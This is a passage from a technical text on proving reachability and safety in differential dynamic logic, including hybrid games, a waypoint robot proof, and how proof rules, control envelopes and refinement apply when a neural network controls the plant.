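⟨α∗⟩P ↔ P ∨ ⟨α⟩⟨α∗⟩P.

Let W be the set of states from which Angel wins. By the axiom, W contains the goal and every state from which she can force the next round to end in W. In the running example, W contains the states from −2 to 0.1. When x is between 0 and 1, every round lowers it by at least 0.01, so W also contains the states up to 0.11, then up to 0.12, and after 90 steps up to 1. In the game with the growing x, we start from the goal and first show that W contains all x ≥ 0. It then follows that W also contains the states from −1 to 0, because the first option leads from there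 to some x ≥ 0 whatever Demon does.

A companion rule, FP (for fixpoint), gives an outer bound on W. If a formula Q holds in every goal state and in every state from which Angel can force Q in one round, then Q holds everywhere in W. This gives a short proof that the lower limit on the cycle length is necessary. Suppose Demon may choose any cycle length s > 0, and let Q be x ≤ 0.1. From any x > 0.1, Demon can pick a cycle so short that x is still above 0.1 at the end, so Angel cannot force Q from there. Hence she wins only from states that are already in the goal. She cannot avoid defeat by playing forever, because every repetition must end after finitely many rounds.

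Some proof steps that are valid in dL fail in games. In dL, [α]S and [α]P together imply [α](S ∧ P), because both formulas cover all runs of α. In game logic, [α]S means only that Demon has some strategy for achieving S, and the strategy for achieving P may be different. For example, a robot may be able to avoid every obstacle by staying parked, and to reach the charging station by driving through an obstacle, but have no way to do both. To prove safety and arrival together in a game, the two proofs therefore have to use the same strategy.

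### A ground robot that follows waypoints

The largest arrival proof for a sampled loop in this line of work is for the ground robot whose differential equations appeared in the section on stalling. *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2019) models the robot in dL as (ctrl; plant)∗. The plant describes the waypoint's position (x, y) in the robot's frame of reference and the robot's speed v, which changes at rate a. Each cycle lasts at most T, and the robot never drives in reverse.

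In each cycle, ctrl first chooses a waypoint, a speed range from v_l to v_h and a path curvature k. A test accepts only combinations that the robot can physically follow. The waypoint must lie ahead, the robot must be within a tolerance ε of the path, and the speed range must be wide enough that the robot's speed cannot jump across it in one cycle. The controller then chooses an acceleration a between −B and A. A second test checks that the speed will stay within the range or that enough distance will remain to correct it before the waypoint.

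On a straight path, the condition for a robot that may be too fast is

vT + aT²/2 + ((v + aT)² − v_h²)/(2B) + ε ≤ distance,

where the distance is the larger of |x| and |y|. The first two terms give the distance covered during the cycle, and the third gives the braking distance afterward. For example, let v = 10 m/s, v_h = 5 m/s, B = 5 m/s², T = 0.1 s and ε = 1 m. Coasting for another cycle then requires at least 1 + 7.5 + 1 = 9.5 meters. On curves, Bohrer and colleagues multiply the travel and braking distance by a factor between 1 and 4, because the inner edge of the permitted track is shorter than the outer edge.

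The safety theorem is a box formula: whenever the robot is within ε of the waypoint, its speed is in the required range. The liveness theorem puts a diamond inside a box:

[(ctrl; plant)∗] ( v > 0 ∧ x > 0 → ⟨(accel; plant)∗⟩ (√(x² + y²) ≤ ε ∧ v_l ≤ v ≤ v_h) ),

where accel is the part of ctrl that chooses the acceleration. Both theorems also assume that A, B, T and ε are positive and that the loop invariant holds at the start. However the robot has driven so far, if it is still moving and has not passed the waypoint, some choice of accelerations takes it there at a permitted speed.

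Bohrer and colleagues split the inner diamond into two reachability lemmas:

- **Speed.** The robot can reach the speed range. If it is too slow, the proof chooses a = A, and the gap v_l − v shrinks. If it is too fast, the proof chooses a = −B, and v − v_h shrinks.
- **Position.** From a speed within the range, the robot can reach the waypoint. The proof chooses a = 0, and x² + y² − ε² falls until it is negative.

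The proof thus describes one simple controller that reaches the waypoint by accelerating or braking fully until the speed is right, then holding it. But another controller can pass the tests without ever arriving. For example, on a straight path with the same numbers as before, plus v_l = 1 m/s and A = 1 m/s², a robot 2 meters from its waypoint is moving at 1 m/s and halves its speed in every cycle of 0.1 seconds. It passes both tests each time, since it still has room to speed up again. Its speed stays positive, so the liveness theorem applies at every reading and guarantees that the waypoint is still reachable. But the robot covers only 0.15 meters in total and never gets there. The theorem is useful for checking that the tests are not too strict, because it shows that a robot that passes them can still reach the waypoint, but it doesn't show that a given controller will do so.

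The liveness proof was also harder, taking 589 user interactions and 225,607 automated steps, compared with 279 and 53,883 for the safety proof. The finished scripts run in 73 and 23 seconds, respectively. Tan and Platzer later proved both reachability properties again with their rules for differential equations.

Bohrer and colleagues also tested several controllers in AirSim, a driving simulator. A simple one that switches between hard left and hard right did not finish the fastest course because it could not follow the long curves. The other controllers finished every course, and the tests recorded no safety violations. Kopylov, Mitsch and colleagues later built a safety net for neural-network waypoint controllers in *Formally Verified Safety Net for Waypoint Navigation Neural Network Controllers*.

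### Current support for diamond formulas

Users still find diamonds harder than boxes. In *RDFdL*, Li, Kubelka and colleagues (2026) connect dL to databases of industrial equipment, so that an engineer can ask questions such as whether an oven can get from one temperature range to another. They report that KeYmaera X has strong support for safety formulas but not for liveness formulas in diamond form, and they express reachability with a box formula instead. Given the tactics that Tan and Platzer built, this assessment seems too harsh for a single differential equation. It is more accurate for loops, where the user has to find both a formula p(n) and a choice of actions that lowers n.

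In *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis*, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2025) instead compute the permitted actions from the goal. They write the control problem as a game in which Angel makes the controller's decisions and Demon makes the environment's. Demon can also control how long the plant runs between readings, which models delays in the control loop. For each decision point, their method computes a set of states from which Angel can still win. The control envelope then permits every action that leads into the next such set. The method handles safety, liveness and combinations of the two in the same way.

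Kabra and colleagues let a control envelope permit any number of loop repetitions, provided that Angel always has a way to exit after finitely many. The rules of the game require her to exit eventually, but a controller running on a real machine has no such requirement. An arrival proof must therefore also show that the controller does not repeat the loop forever.

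## What happens to each rule when the controller is a neural network

When a neural network is in the loop, whether a rule still holds for the system is a separate question from whether dL can express the system. For example, the loop x' = x² − ½ · max(0, x), which contains a single ReLU neuron, has exactly one solution from each starting point, and the reasoning behind the differential variant rule applies to it just as it does to a polynomial equation. But dL has no term for max(0, x), because the function is not differentiable at x = 0.

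### Sampled loops

In a sampled loop, the network appears only in the assignment u := g(x). In Tan and Platzer's rules, u is a constant parameter while the plant moves, so a proof can keep its assumptions about u at every step. Every existence and progress rule therefore applies unchanged, whatever kind of function g is. The proof only needs a condition on the network's output, such as −3 ≤ u ≤ −1.5 whenever the sampled state is between −2 and 1.

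The one-neuron network from the first section violates this condition. Adding a constant gives a network that satisfies it:

g(x) = −3/2 − ½ · max(0, x).

The outputs of this biased neuron lie between −2 and −1.5 on the whole interval. The 18-cycle argument in the previous section covered every input from −3 to −1.5, so it also covers this network.

Teuber and colleagues set up their safety proofs in the same way. They turn the network into a hybrid program. In their cruise control example, this program reads the relative position and speed and sets the acceleration, and then the plant runs for at most T seconds. They describe an activation function as a list of formulas, each with a condition that determines where it applies. This covers sigmoid, ReLU and max-pooling, which passes on the largest of several values. It also covers functions that jump, since neighboring formulas need not agree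 where they meet.

### Continuous feedback, rule by rule

Under continuous feedback, g is part of the differential equation, so the rules depend on what kind of function g is. Tan and Platzer state their rules for polynomial equations. The table below follows from the premises of those rules and the arguments that justify them, but it is not Tan and Platzer's.

| Rule | What it requires of g | Does a ReLU network qualify? |
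|---|---|---|
| K⟨&⟩, DR⟨·⟩ | nothing for the step itself; a unique solution if "some run arrives" is to mean "the system arrives" | yes |
| COR, CR | the same, and a state that changes continuously | yes |
| SAR | the same, and solutions that do not cross the region's boundary infinitely often in a short time | yes, if the goal is closed or the region open |
| BDG, BEx | local Lipschitz continuity | yes |
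| DDG, DEx | local Lipschitz continuity and a limit on how fast g grows | yes, but the plant may not |
| GEx | a global Lipschitz constant for the whole loop | yes, but most nonlinear plants do not |
| Barrier argument | values of g on the edge of the region | yes |
| Differential variant, SP, SP_b | bounds on g wherever the proof needs progress | yes |
| SP_c, set Lyapunov functions | the same, and continuity | yes |
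| Higher-derivative variants | derivatives of g, unless the input first appears in the last derivative taken | only in that exceptional case |

K⟨&⟩ requires the least. If some solution reaches G, and no solution can reach G before P, then that solution reaches P, however many other solutions there are. But if solutions are not unique, the result shows only that at least one of them reaches P. With g(x) = 2√|x| − x², the running example becomes x' = 2√|x|, which has both x(t) = 0 and x(t) = t² as solutions starting from 0. The diamond formula for the goal x ≥ 1 would be true because of the second solution, even though the system might also stay at 0 forever. This can't happen with ReLU or tanh networks because they are locally Lipschitz, whereas √|x| is not locally Lipschitz at 0.

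The general form of SAR relies on polynomial equations having well-behaved solutions. The same reasoning works for a tanh network on a polynomial plant because tanh is analytic (a power series describes it near every point). Tan and Platzer also prove SAR without this reasoning when the goal is closed or the permitted region is open, and these two cases are safer to use for ReLU networks.

For the growth condition in DDG, a bounded network is harmless. Suppose the plant is x' = f(x) + Bu, where f satisfies 2x·f(x) ≤ L‖x‖² + M and the length of B·g(x) never exceeds b. Then

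2x·(f(x) + B·g(x)) ≤ (L + 1)‖x‖² + M + b²,

because 2x·w ≤ ‖x‖² + ‖w‖² for any two vectors. A network with bounded output therefore cannot make such a plant blow up.

A ReLU network also has a global Lipschitz constant. Each layer stretches distances by at most the norm of its weight matrix, so the product of these norms is a Lipschitz constant for the whole network. With a linear plant, this satisfies GEx. But the running example does not satisfy GEx, and no ReLU network can change that. The network's output grows at most linearly, so the x² term dominates for large x, and the loop blows up from some starting points. With the biased neuron, the equation for positive x is x' = (x − 3/2)(x + 1), which blows up from every starting point above 3/2.

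Feedback can also destroy the order in which an existence proof adds variables. Consider u' = u + c, v' = uv, where c is the control input. If c is constant, the proof can add u first and then v, with each equation linear in its own variable, and KeYmaera X proves global existence automatically. If a ReLU neuron instead computes c = max(0, v) continuously, u and v depend on each other, so the proof must treat them as one group, and uv is not linear in that group. The automatic proof fails, as it should, because the solution from u = v = 1 blows up in finite time. If the same neuron runs in a sampled loop, c is constant during each cycle, so the solution cannot blow up within a cycle. In general, a network that reads every variable makes all the variables it influences depend on each other, so automation that worked for the plant alone may be of little help.

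In practice, most nonlinear plants therefore need a bounded region and BEx. To keep the state of the running example between −2 and 1, the barrier argument needs only g(1) < −1 and g(−2) > −4. The biased neuron satisfies both conditions, since g(1) = −2 and g(−2) = −1.5.

The progress argument needs bounds on g(x) for x between 0.1 and 1. The range −2 ≤ g(x) ≤ −1.5 alone gives a rate of 0.5 and a deadline of 1.8 time units, the same as for a constant input. Using the neuron's formula improves the rate to 1 and the deadline to 0.9. The actual time to reach the goal is about 0.65.

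With SP_c, the user does not have to name a rate, but g must be continuous. Suppose, for example, that the controller outputs −x² − x + 0.1 for x > 0.1 and jumps to −1.01 at x = 0.1. The state then falls at a rate of x − 0.1 above the goal and at a rate of 1 at the goal's edge. This rate is positive everywhere on the compact set 0.1 ≤ x ≤ 1, but it has no positive minimum, and the state never reaches the goal. SP_b correctly excludes this controller because no ε > 0 satisfies its premise.

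A higher-derivative variant can handle a ReLU network if it stops at the derivative where the network's output first appears. Control engineers call the order of that derivative the relative degree. A variant of this order needs only bounds on the network g, while each further derivative requires another derivative of g. For example, suppose a network controls the acceleration of the car that starts 1 meter short of its goal while rolling backward at 2 meters per second. The second derivative of the position is then the network's output, so the proof needs no derivative of g. Any ReLU network that keeps the acceleration at 1 or more until arrival gets the car there within about 4.45 seconds. In the running example, the network's output already appears in the first derivative of x, so the second derivative, (2x + g'(x))(x² + g(x)), contains g', which for the biased neuron jumps from 0 to −½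 at x = 0.

### Function symbols for an unknown network

If the network's formula is unknown or too large, we would like to write x' = x² + g(x), where g is an undefined function symbol. Such symbols can have any number of arguments, so one symbol can stand for one output of a network with many inputs. *Approximate Axiomatization for Differentially-Defined Functions* (2025) includes such symbols in its grammar of terms.

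The obstacle is Platzer's smoothness requirement, which a ReLU violates. The requirement comes from the way dL handles derivatives. For every term θ, the logic has another term (θ)', its differential, whose value is the sum of

(∂θ/∂x) · x'

over all variables x. A differential has a value in every state, even when no differential equation is running, which is what allows a prover to calculate with derivatives by rewriting terms. If g were a ReLU, (g(x))' would have no value at x = 0.

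The restriction also applies when a user later replaces the symbol with a specific function, because *A Uniform Substitution Calculus for Differential Dynamic Logic* (2015) relies on the replacement having smooth values. A theorem about an arbitrary g with outputs between −3 and −1.5 therefore covers tanh networks in that range but not the biased neuron. One could replace max(0, x) with the smooth function ln(1 + e^(100x))/100, which differs from it by at most 0.007, but the theorem would then be about a slightly different network.

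In a sampled loop, predicate symbols avoid the restriction, since Platzer lets them stand for any relation between numbers. Let G(x, u) mean that u is the network's output in state x. The controller is then

u := ∗; ?G(x, u)

and the theorem assumes that every state has exactly one output and that it lies in the permitted range. The words "exactly one" matter in a diamond formula. If a state had two outputs, the diamond could choose the more favorable one, and if it had none, every run would end at the test. This works for ReLU networks and for networks whose output jumps. It does not work for continuous feedback, because a test applies only at one instant, whereas the differential equation needs the network's output throughout the motion.

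In *Comparison Invariants for Verifying Control Invariance*, Panja and Platzer (2026) relax the smoothness requirement and assume only that function symbols are continuous. Where a proof needs local Lipschitz continuity, they add it as a formula, LocLip(η), which the user has to prove. Here η is a comparison function, not a network, and it limits how fast a quantity h can fall. If the Lie derivative of h is at least η(h), and a new variable z starts no higher than h and follows z' = η(z), then h stays at or above z. They prove this by showing that e^(kτ) · (h − z) stays nonnegative, where k is a Lipschitz constant and τ is a clock. The calculation differentiates h and z but not η.

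The same is true of the basic arrival rule, which differentiates the variant p but not the network. The language of dL therefore requires smoothness, but the argument does not. A version of dL with Lipschitz function symbols could allow ReLU networks under continuous feedback, though it would have to prevent users from differentiating g(x) itself. Panja and Platzer do not develop such a version, and their axioms concern safety.

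### Smooth activation functions

For tanh and sigmoid networks, one can extend the language with the activation function itself. Platzer and Tan (2019), in *Differential Equation Invariance Axiomatization*, give three conditions for adding a function to dL's terms:

- the function is smooth;
- the language can express its partial derivatives;
- for every term and every differential equation, one can compute an order N at which the N-th Lie derivative is a combination of the lower ones, with terms of the language as coefficients.

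The second condition means, for example, that one cannot add the sine without also being able to express the cosine.

Noetherian functions meet all three conditions. They are polynomial combinations of a finite list of analytic functions. The partial derivatives of the listed functions must be polynomials in the inputs and the functions on the list. Tanh and the sigmoid σ each need only a one-entry list, since their derivatives are 1 − tanh² and σ(1 − σ). Function symbols can be nested, so an entire network with these activations is a term, however long. Tan and Platzer state that such extensions are compatible with their arrival rules.

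The networks that fit best into dL's differential equations lead to harder arithmetic. With Noetherian terms, dL still reduces every question about an invariant to a question about real numbers, but there may be no algorithm to answer it. Platzer and Tan point out that quantifier elimination, the standard decision method, fails when the language includes the exponential function, and that adding sine and cosine makes the arithmetic undecidable. Teuber and colleagues list the safety problem as decidable for networks with polynomial pieces, including ReLU networks, but not for sigmoid networks.

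For tanh, one can also stay within polynomials by giving each neuron its own variable. Take the controller g(x) = −2.2 − 0.7 · tanh(x) and let z stand for tanh(x). By the chain rule, the closed loop becomes

x' = x² − 2.2 − 0.7z, z' = (1 − z²)(x² − 2.2 − 0.7z).

The formula −1 < z < 1 is an invariant, because z stops changing at −1 and at 1, and a solution cannot reach such a point in finite time. The control input therefore stays between −2.9 and −1.5. The rest of the proof is the same as for a constant input, with the staging set 0.1 ≤ x ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ z ≤ 1 and a rate of at least 0.5. The plant therefore reaches x ≤ 0.1 from every start with 0.1 < x ≤ 1 when the neuron acts continuously.

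The proof uses only the bound on z, not the fact that z = tanh(x), so it covers more systems than the actual loop. A proof for a controller that depends on the exact shape of tanh would need stronger facts about z. This method suits small networks because a large one would add thousands of variables.

### ReLU networks as cases

A ReLU network is linear on each of finitely many regions, so one can write a continuous-feedback loop as a program with one differential equation per region. For the biased neuron this is

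( {x' = x² − x/2 − 3/2 & x ≥ 0} ∪ {x' = x² − 3/2 & x ≤ 0} )∗.

Both domain constraints include x = 0. If the first were x > 0, a run could never pass from the first equation to the second, because it would have to stop before reaching x = 0.

If the whole path to the goal lies in one region, as it does for the goal x ≤ 0.1, the proof needs only that region's equation. To reach the goal x ≤ −0.5, the state must cross the kink at x = 0. An equational variant proves that the first equation takes the state to exactly x = 0, and a second variant proves that the second equation takes it from there to −0.5. Since x falls at a rate of at least 1 in both regions, it gets from 1 to −0.5 within 1.5 time units.

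This method becomes difficult if the user does not know in advance which regions the solution will pass through. The variant rule for loops requires at least a fixed amount of progress on every pass, but a solution can cut across the corner of a region in an arbitrarily short time. No fixed decrease per pass is then guaranteed, which is the same problem that ever shorter control cycles cause. The single differential variant in the table avoids this problem because it measures progress over time, regardless of how many regions the solution crosses.

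### Letting the input vary within bounds

Bounds on the network's output are often available even when its formula is useless for a proof. It would then help to replace g(x) with an input that can change at any moment within those bounds. Basic dL has no notation for such an input, because a variable without a differential equation stays constant during the motion.

This convention is easy to overlook. Panja and Platzer want to prove that a system has some control input that keeps a quantity h nonnegative. Their rule concludes

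∃u [x' = f(x, u)] h ≥ 0,

in which u is chosen once and then stays constant. But the rule's premise allows a different u in every state. Suppose a follower at position x must stay within distance 1 of a target at position s², where s' = 1 and 0 ≤ s ≤ 4. The follower moves at speed x' = u with 0 ≤ u ≤ 8, and h = 1 − (x − s²)². In every state, u = 2s keeps the distance constant, which satisfies the premise with the comparison function η = 0. Starting from x = 0 and s = 0, however, no constant speed works. To be close enough at s = 2, the speed has to be between 1.5 and 2.5, but at s = 4 it has to be between 3.75 and 4.25. The premise supports a controller that keeps adjusting u, but not the conclusion as dL defines it. In Panja and Platzer's own example, a cruise control system, the difference does not matter because the constant input u = 0 keeps the car safe.

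Platzer (2015), in *Differential Hybrid Games*, provides the missing notation. In a differential game

x' = f(x, y, z) &ᵈ y ∈ Y & z ∈ Z,

Demon controls y and Angel controls z throughout the motion. Angel knows Demon's current input when she chooses her own, and she decides when the motion ends. The inputs may jump, but they must be measurable functions of time, a condition that every realistic controller meets.

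For an arrival proof, the network's output belongs to Demon. In the running example, Angel has no input of her own, and the claim is

0.1 < x ≤ 1 → ⟨x' = x² + y &ᵈ −3 ≤ y ≤ −1.5⟩ x ≤ 0.1.

If Angel wins against every such y, she also wins against the input that a particular network produces along its own solution. Platzer's differential game variants prove such claims. When only Demon has an input, the condition is the same as for an ordinary differential variant, except that it must hold for every permitted y. The deadline of 1.8 time units therefore holds even if the input changes constantly.

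For these games, Platzer requires f to be bounded and to have a single Lipschitz constant in x that works for all inputs. These conditions rule out blow-up in advance, but they also exclude x². One can replace x² with min(x², 4), which changes nothing for states between −2 and 2. Platzer notes that min and max are definable in real arithmetic. The user must then prove that the state stays in this range, instead of proving that a solution exists. Tan and Platzer name differential games as a direction for extending their own rules.

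The set Y is also the same in every state, while useful bounds on a network usually depend on the state. One can express such bounds by moving them into f. Suppose all that is known about a network is that its output differs from −x/2 by at most 0.01. The loop is then

x' = x² − x/2 + 0.01y &ᵈ −1 ≤ y ≤ 1.

Between x = 0.1 and x = 0.4, x² − x/2 is at most −0.04, so x falls at a rate of at least 0.03 whatever Demon does, and it gets from 0.4 to 0.1 within 10 time units. A constant range for the output would not be enough to prove this, because it would allow both the strongest push (at x = 0.4) and the weakest (at x = 0.1) in every state.

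What the theorem means depends on which player controls the input that the network would set. Platzer's main example is an airship whose propeller can produce a speed of up to p, in a wind v with turbulence of up to r. If r > p, the turbulence can overpower the propeller, and if p > |v| + r, the propeller can overpower all wind. In between, the airship has to maneuver cleverly to avoid obstacles. The formula lets the player who wants to avoid obstacles control the propeller, so proving it shows that some way of flying is safe, but a network trained to fly the airship may have learned a different way.

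### Networks that choose the highest-scoring action

Many controllers choose from a short list of actions. The network scores each action, and the controller takes the one with the highest score. The scores change continuously with the state, but the chosen action changes abruptly when a different action's score becomes the highest.

Suppose the running example has two actions, "push" with u = −1.5 and "coast" with u = 0. A network scores "push" as x − 0.5 and "coast" as 0, and ties go to "push". Under continuous feedback from x = 1, the state falls to 0.5 at t ≈ 0.58, and the solution ends there. The state cannot fall below 0.5, because the controller would coast there and x would rise. It also cannot stay at 0.5 or rise above it, because the controller would push and x would fall.

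This failure differs from both blow-up and stalling, and it makes BEx false because the solution stays in the interval from −2 to 1 but does not last until t = 1. Control theorists also use weaker definitions of a solution, under which the state would stay at 0.5 while pushing and coasting balance out. dL does not count this as a solution because it requires the differential equation to hold at every instant.

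Swapping the actions, so that the controller coasts at 0.5 and above and pushes below 0.5, causes the opposite problem. Under dL's definition, the only solution starting from exactly 0.5 rises and blows up at t = 2. But many engineers would also accept a solution that violates the equation at a single instant, since one instant has no physical effect. That allows a second solution, which falls from the start and reaches the goal x ≤ 0.1 at t ≈ 0.29, so whether the system reaches its goal depends on the definition of a solution.

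Sampling removes both problems. The controller compares the scores once per cycle, resolves any tie, and holds the chosen action until the cycle ends, so the plant follows a polynomial equation with a constant input. But sampling does not guarantee progress. With the original scores and a cycle of 0.1 time units, every cycle runs to its end, yet the state never reaches the goal. After coming down from x = 1, it stays between about 0.37 and 0.53. Replacing "coast" with a stronger push, u = −3, puts both actions in the range from −3 to −1.5, and the state then reaches the goal within 18 cycles, however often the network switches between them.

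## Why a safety proof carries over to the network and a reachability proof does not

A proof that covers every control input from −3 to −1.5 also covers every network whose outputs stay in that range. Most dL work on learned controllers relies on this by proving a property of a control envelope, which permits many actions in each state, and then showing that the network takes only permitted actions. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) recommends making the envelope as general as possible, so that one proof covers a large family of controllers.

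This is good advice for safety, but a general envelope also permits controllers that never reach the goal. In an example from the same study, a controller sets the velocity v of a car at position p once per cycle. The envelope permits every v with p + Tv > 0, which keeps the position positive. If p is positive, v = 0 satisfies this condition, so a controller that never moves the car is provably safe.

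### From the envelope to the network

Teuber and colleagues call their method VerSAILLE, short for "Verifiably Safe AI via Logically Linked Envelopes". Their example is adaptive cruise control, with one car following another that drives at constant speed. The gap between the cars is p, and it changes at rate v, which is negative while the follower is catching up. The controller sets a, the rate at which v changes, at least every T time units. The plant is p' = v, v' = a, and safety means p > 0. Full braking is a = B, where B is positive because braking makes the gap shrink more slowly and then grow.

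The first step is to prove the envelope safe in dL. This envelope always permits full braking, and it permits other values of a only under certain conditions. The proof uses the loop invariant

p > 0 ∧ 2Bp ≥ v².

Under full braking, a closing gap shrinks by another v²/(2B) before it starts to grow, so braking can still prevent a collision as long as the invariant holds.

The second step turns the envelope into an output condition with ModelPlex, a technique that Stefan Mitsch and Platzer published in 2016. An output condition ζ is a formula about the current state and the proposed new output, here written a⁺. It is correct if

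ζ → ⟨ctrl⟩ a = a⁺

is valid, where ctrl is the envelope. In other words, whenever ζ holds, some run of the envelope produces exactly the output a⁺. For outputs other than full braking, the main part of the condition in the cruise control example is

2B(p + Tv + T²a⁺/2) > (v + Ta⁺)².

This is the strict form of the invariant's second inequality, evaluated at the end of a full cycle. Another part covers cycles in which v changes sign, because the gap may then be smallest before the cycle ends.

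Teuber and colleagues use B = 100 and T = 0.1. Suppose the gap p is 5 and v is −25. The invariant holds because 2Bp = 1,000 is greater than v² = 625. But the car must not coast through the next cycle, because with a⁺ = 0 the left-hand side of the condition is 500, which is less than 625. The network has to output an a⁺ of more than about 21.6.

The third step represents the network g as a hybrid program, its mirror:

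a⁺ := ∗; ?κ; a := a⁺.

The formula κ is true exactly when a⁺ = g(p, v). The mirror chooses an arbitrary output, discards it if κ is false, and otherwise stores it. Written out, κ would contain auxiliary variables for all the neurons, but knowing that such a formula exists is enough to make the network a program that dL can refer to.

The last step takes place outside dL. A network verifier searches the states that satisfy the invariant for one in which the network's output violates ζ. The soundness theorem can be stated as follows:

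Suppose init → [(ctrl; plant)∗] safe is valid, with loop invariant I and output condition ζ. If a sound verifier shows that the network's output satisfies ζ for every state in I, then init → [(mirror; plant)∗] safe is also valid.

The proof is by induction on control cycles. At the start of a cycle the state satisfies I, so the network's output satisfies ζ. By the definition of ζ, the envelope could have produced the same output. The plant therefore moves to a state that the envelope's loop can also reach, and every such state satisfies both I and the safety condition. The argument works for any number of cycles, so the guarantee has no time limit, even though the verifier checked only single outputs.

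Restricting the check to I also means that the network's outputs need not be sensible in states it never reaches, such as those after a collision.

Teuber and colleagues leave secondary goals, such as saving energy or not falling behind, to the network's training, and the theorem does not cover them. The envelope always permits full braking, so a network that outputs 100 (full braking) in every state passes the check, even though its gap to the car in front eventually grows without limit.

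### Which properties refinement preserves

Differential refinement logic (dRL) adds formulas to dL that compare two programs. The formula α ≤ β, read as "α refines β", is true in a state if β can reach every state that α can reach from there. Prebet and Platzer (2024), in *Uniform Substitution for Differential Refinement Logic*, give the axiom

α ≤ β → ([β]P → [α]P).

If P holds after every run of the envelope, it also holds after every run of a network that refines the envelope. For diamond formulas, the direction is reversed. Applying the axiom to ¬P and taking the contrapositive gives

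α ≤ β → (⟨α⟩P → ⟨β⟩P).

If the network can reach the goal, the envelope can too. The converse does not follow, because the run that takes the envelope to the goal may not be one of the network's runs.

The extreme case is the program ?false, which has no runs. It refines every program and satisfies every box formula but no diamond formula. A controller that crashes before producing its first output corresponds to ?false in the model.

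The running example shows the same problem with a controller that works normally. When the envelope permits every u from −3 to 0, choosing u = −3 takes the state from x = 0.5 to the goal x ≤ 0.1. The output of the one-neuron network without a bias stays within this envelope, but at x = 0.5 it is −0.25, which cancels the plant's own growth, so the state is 0.5 at every reading and never reaches the goal.

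Prebet and Platzer's axioms extend refinement from the controllers to the whole loops if two conditions hold. The network's mirror must refine the envelope, and after each output of the network, the plant in the network's loop must refine the plant in the envelope's loop. The second condition is trivial here because both loops have the same plant. The first is decidable for controllers without loops or undefined symbols, but deciding it could still take a lot of computation for a large network.

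The refinement needs to hold only in states that the network's own loop reaches. Prebet and Platzer's *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) automates this kind of local argument in KeYmaera X and tests it on the aircraft collision avoidance system ACAS X. Researchers had proved ACAS X safe using a formula that was easy to understand but too slow to evaluate in flight. A faster formula is equivalent only under the model's initial assumptions. Carrying the safety proof over to the faster formula had taken more than 200 proof steps by hand, and takes 16 with local refinement.

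The same work also derives a car controller that runs at fixed time limits from one that reacts to events instantly. The timed controller may react late, so it has to stop accelerating earlier. Safety carries over to it, but a proof that the original car can reach a point just short of the obstacle would not, because the timed car may be unable to get that close.

In dRL, one differential equation refines another only if both have the same right-hand side throughout the motion. Under continuous feedback, the network's output changes at every instant, so the network does not refine an envelope that holds u constant within each cycle, even if all its outputs are in the permitted range. VerSAILLE avoids this problem because it models sampled loops.

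### Splitting arrival into a bound and an existence proof

An envelope can still help prove that the network reaches the goal if we split the claim in two. First, we prove that no run of the envelope lasts for time B without reaching the goal. This is a box formula, so it carries over to the network. Second, we prove that the system can run for time B under the network. Together, these imply that the network reaches the goal.

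For a single differential equation, the axiom K⟨&⟩ combines the same two parts. The version below for control loops is derived from published rules, but neither Teuber and colleagues nor Prebet and Platzer state it as a theorem. Teuber and colleagues' case studies with trained networks concern only safety. The example here uses a single neuron, so it demonstrates the logic but not the effort that a large network would require.

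**The bound.** The envelope permits −3 ≤ u ≤ −1.5. To measure the total time, add a clock s that starts at 0 and that nothing resets. The claim is

0.1 < x ≤ 1 ∧ s = 0 → [( u := ∗; ?(−3 ≤ u ≤ −1.5); t := 0; { x' = x² + u, t' = 1, s' = 1 & t ≤ 0.1 } )∗] (s ≥ 1.8 → x ≤ 0.1).

A suitable loop invariant is

−2 ≤ x ≤ 1 ∧ (x ≤ 0.1 ∨ x ≤ 1 − s/2).

The invariant holds at the start because s = 0 and x ≤ 1. As before, the state cannot leave the interval from −2 to 1. While x is between 0.1 and 1, it falls at a rate of at least 0.5, so it stays at or below 1 − s/2. Once x reaches 0.1, it cannot rise above 0.1 again, because its rate of change there is at most 0.01 − 1.5. When s ≥ 1.8, 1 − s/2 is at most 0.1, so both alternatives in the invariant imply x ≤ 0.1.

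The neuron with a bias from the previous section satisfies the output condition −3 ≤ u⁺ ≤ −1.5 whenever x is between −2 and 1. By the VerSAILLE theorem, the box formula therefore also holds for the loop in which this neuron sets u. Adding the test ?t = 0.1 at the end of each cycle fixes the period, and the formula still holds because the test only removes runs.

**The existence proof.** It remains to prove that the neuron's loop with the fixed period can reach s ≥ 1.8. This requires three facts.

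1. For every permitted input, the plant's solution lasts for the whole cycle. Since the interval from −2 to 1 traps the state, the axiom BEx gives

−2 ≤ x ≤ 1 → ∀u (−3 ≤ u ≤ −1.5 → ⟨t := 0; { x' = x² + u, t' = 1, s' = 1 & t ≤ 0.1 }; ?t = 0.1⟩ −2 ≤ x ≤ 1).

2. The network always returns an output. Otherwise the test ?κ in its mirror would end every run. Teuber and colleagues prove that for each input there is an output that satisfies κ. The check against the output condition then guarantees that it lies in the permitted range.

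3. Every cycle has a minimum length, here 0.1, so 18 cycles add up to 1.8. Without one, Zeno behavior could keep s below 1.8 forever. In the cruise control model, T is only an upper limit, and the plant may stop at any time before it. The minimum is therefore an additional assumption about the hardware, and the safety proof does not supply it.

The variant rule for loops combines these facts. With p(n) ≡ −2 ≤ x ≤ 1 ∧ s ≥ 1.8 − 0.1n, the start satisfies p(18), and each cycle leads from p(n) to p(n − 1). This proves ⟨loop⟩ s ≥ 1.8.

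**Combining the two parts.** Teuber, Ulbrich and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Dynamic Logic*, derive the general rule

[α](P → Q) → (⟨α⟩P → ⟨α⟩Q).

Taking P as s ≥ 1.8 and Q as x ≤ 0.1 gives ⟨loop⟩ x ≤ 0.1. The neuron has only one output in each state and the period is fixed, so the truth of this diamond formula does not depend on a favorable choice of input or timing. The system itself reaches the goal within 18 cycles, and from x = 1 it does so during the seventh.

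The neuron without a bias shows that neither part is enough by itself. When its loop starts at x = 1, it satisfies the bound, but only because the state blows up before time 1.8. When it starts at x = 0.5, time can pass forever, but no bound holds.

### What the split requires of the envelope

The envelope −3 ≤ u ≤ 0 has no valid bound, whatever the value of B, because it permits an input that keeps the state at 0.5 forever. The biased neuron also obeys this envelope and reaches the goal, but the envelope alone is not enough to prove that it does. A reachability proof usually needs a narrower envelope than a safety proof.

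In the cruise control example, suppose the car starts with a gap of 50 and should close it to 20. The safe envelope has no deadline for this because the car may always brake. Suppose instead that v starts between −10 and −1. While the gap is larger than 20, we could require

−10 ≤ v + 0.1a⁺ ≤ −1,

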